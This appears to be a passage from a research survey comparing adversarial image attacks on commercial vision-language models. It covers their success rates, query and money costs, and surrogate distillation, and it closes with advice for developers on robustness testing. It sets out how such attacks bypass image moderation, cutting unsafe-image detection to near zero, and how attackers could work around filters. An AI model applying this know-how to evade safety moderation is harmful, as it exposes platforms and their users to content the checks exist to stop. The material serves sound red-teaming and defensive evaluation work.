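Learning about a target takes queries and sometimes training. The table below compares the main cases, including two attacks not named earlier. IAU-FOA, from *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, uses five copies of the image at each step, with different brightness and colour balance. PRAF-Attack, from *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, first matches a coarse version of the intended picture, then finer versions.

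| Attack | Surrogate | Target queries | Training on target's output | Budget | Judge's rule | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O-Attack | 3 CLIP models | 0 | none | 16/255 | similarity above 0.5 | GPT-5.4 77.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 81.6% |
| IAU-FOA | 3 CLIP models, DINOv2, InternVL3-1B | 0 | none | 16/255 | 0.5 or more | GPT-5.4 67.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 74.4% |
| PRAF-Attack | 3 CLIP models, DINOv2, InternVL3-1B | 0 | none | 16/255 | above 0.5 | GPT-5.4 60.8%, Claude 4.6 69.2% |
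| FRA-Attack | 3 CLIP models | 0 | none | 16/255 | above 0.5 | GPT-5.4 44.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 76.8% |
| MPCAttack | 3 CLIP models, DINOv2, InternVL3-1B | 0 | none | 16/255 | above 0.5 | GPT-5 88.0%, Claude 3.5 8.2% |
| VISTA-Proxy | 8 public encoders | 0 | none | 16/255 | 0.3 or more | GPT-5 93%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 64% |
| VISTA-Victim | 8 public encoders | 121 per image | none | 16/255 | 0.3 or more | GPT-5 97%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 70% |
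| Image comparisons | 3 CLIP models | up to 1,000 per image | none | 32/255 | untargeted: target denies the object is there | GPT-5 mini 80.7%, Claude Opus 4 64.9% |
| Copied digit classifier | small neural network | 6,400 once | labels | about 76/255 | untargeted: wrong digit | Amazon 96.8%, Google 97.2% |
| Copied question answerer | small language model | 76,130 once | answers | text | wrong answer | ChatGPT-3.5 about 37% |
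| Jailbreaks after distillation | Qwen-2.5 14B | 52,000 once | answers | text | best of ten scores, 0 to 1 | Gemma-2 27B: score up to 0.10 |
| Copied radiology model | IDEFICS | 1,500 once | reports | – | – | CheXagent: no attack test |

In every case where the attacker trained a surrogate on the target's output, the target was a digit classifier, a text model or an open radiology model, not a commercial VLM.

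### One attack, four sets of scores

Ranking the attacks by the last column would be a mistake. The scores of M-Attack, which many papers use as a baseline, show why. All four tests below used a budget of 16/255.

| Test | Surrogates | Pairs | Threshold | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | "Ensemble" | 100 | 0.3 | GPT-5: 96% | Sonnet 4.6: 9% | 3.5 Flash: 81% |
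| Nie and colleagues | 3 CLIP models | 1,000 | 0.5 | GPT-5.4: 29.1% | Sonnet 4.6: 42.8% | 3.1 Flash-Lite: 38.2% |
| IAU-FOA paper | 3 CLIP models, DINOv2, InternVL3-1B | 1,000 | 0.5 | GPT-5.4: 21.9% | Sonnet 4.6: 42.5% | 3.5 Flash: 30.9% |
| PRAF-Attack paper | 3 CLIP models | 1,000 | 0.5 | GPT-5.4: 23.0% | 4.6: 44.2% | 3.1: 27.9% |

The GPT scores come from different models and thresholds. On GPT-4o, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered M-Attack's score by 25 points. A similar drop would take the 96% on GPT-5 to about 70%. The remaining gap of about 40 points would then be due to the newer model, the choice of images and other differences.

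The Claude scores are harder to explain. At least three of the four tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the lowest score comes from the most lenient threshold. In the PRAF-Attack tests, M-Attack succeeded on 19.7% of images at a threshold of 0.7, more than twice the rate Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found at 0.3.

Chance cannot account for the gap between 9% and 43% either. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy give a 95% confidence interval of 4.8% to 16.2% for their 9%. A set of 100 pairs can also be unusually hard or easy. In the IAU-FOA paper, three attacks averaged 64%, 69% and 86% on 100 pairs across six commercial models, but 54%, 59% and 75% on the full 1,000. All three fell by about 10 points, so the smaller set was probably easier. For IAU-FOA on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was 15 points, which is less than half the 34-point gap.

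Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's version of M-Attack seems to have been unusually strong on Gemini and unusually weak on Claude. It scored 81% on Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared with 30.9% in the IAU-FOA tests. The threshold explains perhaps half of the gap, since VISTA-Victim lost 26 points on the same model when the threshold rose from 0.3 to 0.5. A harsh judge or a faulty copy of M-Attack would presumably have lowered the scores on every target, so neither seems to explain the weak result on Claude.

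The choice of encoders could explain this pattern. Encoders with 32-pixel patches had worked best against Claude 3.7, and those with smaller patches against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5. Only one of VISTA's eight encoders has 32-pixel patches, compared with one of M-Attack's usual three. If Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy ran M-Attack on all eight with equal weights, the encoder that matters most for Claude had little influence. But this explanation is incomplete, because M-Attack's score on Claude hardly changed when the IAU-FOA tests ran it on five surrogates, only one of which had 32-pixel patches.

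The wording of the request is a less likely explanation for the differences in success. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy asked the target models to describe the image, while the IAU-FOA tests limited the description to 25 words and the PRAF-Attack tests limited it to 20. But when Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tried four wordings on VISTA-Proxy's images, success on Claude stayed between 61% and 64%.

The conflict affects how much the guidance seems to help. At a threshold of 0.5, VISTA-Victim succeeded on 31% of images against Claude Sonnet 4.6, less than M-Attack achieved without guidance in three other tests. Perhaps the Claude test was harder than the others in some unreported way. Or perhaps VISTA's guidance made up for an ensemble poorly suited to Claude, and would have helped less with a better one.

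Results for other baselines also vary between tests. The diffusion-based attack by Guo and colleagues scored 0% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the VISTA tests and 27.7% in the IAU-FOA tests, even though the IAU-FOA tests again used the stricter threshold. Yuan and colleagues ran M-Attack-V2 without the extra photographs that it normally adds to the intended image, so their figures are for a weaker version of the attack.

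Even the two strongest attacks in the first table are hard to rank. O-Attack scored 7 points higher than IAU-FOA on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but M-Attack-V2, a baseline in both papers, also scored higher on that model in O-Attack's tests (76.4%) than in IAU-FOA's (63.0%). O-Attack beat M-Attack-V2 by 5 points and IAU-FOA beat it by 11, although O-Attack had the larger gain over M-Attack. Ranking the two would require running both on the same images.

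### Fixed costs and costs per image

Success rates from different papers may not be comparable, but query counts are. Suppose an attacker wants N adversarial images. Let q be the number of guidance queries per image, F the number of queries needed to collect a training set, c the price of a query and T the cost of computing for the training. Beyond the computing that every attack needs for each image, the costs are:

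- open ensemble: 0
- guidance: N × q × c
- distillation: F × c + T

Distillation becomes cheaper than guidance when N exceeds

(F × c + T) / (q × c).

If training were free, the break-even point would be F/q images. Angell and colleagues used 52,000 answers from each teacher, and VISTA-Victim uses 121 queries per image, so it would be about 430 images. With the 1,000 queries per image that the comparison attack allows, it would be 52 images.

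The figure of 52,000 answers comes from text models, and nobody knows whether a VLM student would need more or fewer. Even the text students may have needed fewer, because their similarity to the teacher levelled off well before the end of the training pass. If a fifth of the answers is enough, the break-even point against VISTA-Victim falls to 86 images.

These figures compare only the number of queries, but the attacker wants extra successes. VISTA-Victim beat VISTA-Proxy, which gets its guidance from an open model, by 4 percentage points on GPT-5 and Gemini and by 6 on Claude. At 121 queries per image, each additional success took about 3,000 queries (121/0.04) on GPT-5 and Gemini and about 2,000 on Claude. The gaps were too small to rule out chance, so the true number could be much higher, and the queries may not have added any successes.

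A distilled surrogate trained on 52,000 answers would have to produce 17 to 26 additional successes to match that price. That is a gain of about 2 percentage points over 1,000 images, or about 20 points over 100 images. No current result makes a 20-point gain likely.

An attacker can also use a fixed number of queries and avoid training and maintaining a model. Hu and colleagues' grid questions reveal the target's patch size in about 8,000 queries, and using such information raised success on Claude 3.7 by 5 points. If that gain is real and holds over 1,000 images, each extra success takes 160 queries. On GPT-4o, where the researchers needed five sweeps and gained 8 points, it would take at least 500. Both figures are well below what VISTA-Victim's guidance requires.

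### What the queries cost in money

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report that one guidance query through the providers' paid interfaces in 2026 cost $0.00127 on GPT-5, $0.00171 on Gemini 3.5 Flash and $0.00176 on Claude Sonnet 4.6. At these prices, guidance costs between 15 and 21 cents per image, and each additional success costs between $3.55 and $5.17.

A distiller would collect captions, which were priced separately because they were needed for scoring. At those rates, 52,000 captions would cost about $107 from GPT-5, $129 from Gemini and $56 from Claude. If the comparison uses money instead of queries and still treats training as free, distillation would break even with guidance at about 700 images on GPT-5, 630 on Gemini and 260 on Claude. Longer captions or larger images would cost more.

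Training would probably cost money. If the computing cost $500, an invented figure, the break-even point would rise to between 2,600 and 4,000 images. The attacker would also need people to prepare the data, choose a student model and check that it had learned something. Costs could rise further if providers detected the mass querying and blocked the attacker's accounts.

Every approach needs computing time for each image, including those that use a distilled surrogate. On Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's hardware, M-Attack took 1.1 minutes per image and VISTA-Victim took 9.1, so a thousand images would take about 19 and 152 hours. VISTA-Proxy takes about as long as VISTA-Victim when the time spent querying the local model is included. An attack that uses a whole distilled VLM could be slower than one that uses a few encoders, because each step must also run the language model.

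Cost is therefore not much of an obstacle to collecting the answers. It is less certain that distillation would improve success beyond what the attacker can get for free, such as the 13 points that two extra public models added on GPT-6 Astra.

### When the target changes

A distilled surrogate saves queries only if the attacker makes enough images while it still resembles the target. An attacker who makes ten images a week would take 43 weeks to reach the break-even point of 430 images. If the provider replaces the model after 13 weeks, the 52,000 queries used to build the surrogate will have produced only 130 images. That is 400 queries per image, more than three times what guidance would have needed.

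Success rates change between model versions. In August 2026, the IAU-FOA researchers repeated their tests on five newer models. IAU-FOA's success rate fell from 69.6% on GPT-5.5 to between 55.7% and 61.4% on the three GPT-5.6 models, and from 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 75.6% on Opus 5. It rose slightly from Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.7 Flash. PRAF-Attack succeeded more often on Claude 4.7 (76.5%) than on Claude 4.6 (69.2%).

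These changes do not show how quickly a distilled surrogate would become less effective. A provider may have changed the encoder, the training or only how it resizes images, and a student might remain mostly effective after some of these changes. Nie and colleagues point out that updates to the service can also alter a model's outputs, so an attacker may not notice when the target has changed. Retraining an existing student might take far fewer answers than training the first one, since the text students gained most of their similarity early in training, but this too is a guess.

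### Conditions under which distillation could pay

Under the cost model, distillation is the better choice when the attacker can spread its fixed cost over many images and the results from public ensembles could be improved on. The table separates experimental measurements from assumptions an attacker would have to make.

| Condition | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Public ensembles often fail | O-Attack reached 49.2% on Seed 2.0 Lite, and 25% on Kimi K2.5 at a budget of 8/255 | A distilled surrogate would succeed on many of the remaining images |
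| The target has an unusual encoder | On open VLMs, attacks did worse when the surrogate's encoder differed from the target's | Resistant commercial models have such encoders, and a student can learn their behaviour from captions |
| The task is narrow | A student came close to a radiology model's report scores after 1,500 queries | The student would also share the target's mistakes on altered images |
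| The attacker needs many images | Query counts for guidance and for text students | A VLM student would need about as many answers as a text student |
| The target stays the same | Ensemble success changes between versions | A student's value would change as well |

Narrowing the task changes the query comparison the most. If distillation took 1,500 queries instead of 52,000, VISTA-Victim would use as many after only 12 or 13 images. The student could also learn just the question the attacker cares about, such as whether a picture breaks a platform's rules, instead of imitating the target on everything.

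Distillation can add little on a narrow task if public ensembles already succeed at it. Nie and colleagues tested O-Attack on models moderating images for illegal activity, violence, sexual content and shocking content, without querying the models beforehand. GPT-5.5 detected 76.3% of the unaltered unsafe images on average, but only 9.1% of the altered ones. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate dropped from 65.7% to 1.0%. Even a perfect distilled surrogate could have lowered these rates further by at most 9.1 and 1.0 percentage points, respectively. Moderation otherwise looks ideal for distillation because the question is fixed and images are plentiful.

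An unusual encoder, by contrast, leaves a lot of room for distillation to help, but it is also the hardest kind to learn from captions, and a student with a frozen public encoder would not learn it at all. Distillation may therefore need the most queries where it is most useful, and the 52,000 queries could be far too few.

### Which attacker a developer should test against

A developer who wants to know how easily outsiders can mislead a VLM should start with the best current attack that uses an open ensemble, because it requires the fewest resources to run. Testing with an older method such as M-Attack would make the model look safer than it is, since M-Attack does far worse than O-Attack with the same three encoders.

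Because the baselines conflict, the developer should use about 1,000 image pairs, report several thresholds and include M-Attack as a reference point. If M-Attack scores far above or below its usual rate on a commercial model, something in the test is unusual, and the other scores should be treated with the same caution.

Filters should be tested against attackers who know about them. In the IAU-FOA paper, a small median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, lowered the average success rate on six commercial models from 85.5% to 60.5%. JPEG compression lowered it only to 80.3%. In a test of 50 images, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found that averaging neighbouring pixels cut VISTA's success on GPT-5 from 94% to 56%. They applied the filter to finished images, so the attack was not optimized against it. An attacker who worked out the filter from a few thousand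 queries could include it in the optimization, as Hu and colleagues did with resizing.

Whether the developer should also simulate a distilled surrogate depends on its model's encoder. Unlike outsiders, the developer has access to the model's internal vectors, so it can compare the encoder directly with CLIP, SigLIP and other public ones. If the encoder closely resembles one of them, an open ensemble is probably the more realistic threat.

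If it does not, the developer can train a small open VLM on the model's own captions and run the same attack on it before and after training. Generating the captions takes only compute, and no outside provider can restrict the queries. The developer can also check whether the student's encoder becomes more like the model's own as the number of captions grows, which an outside attacker cannot do. As a control, a second student should train on the same pictures with captions from an unrelated model. Researchers without access to a commercial model could run the same comparison with an open VLM as the target.
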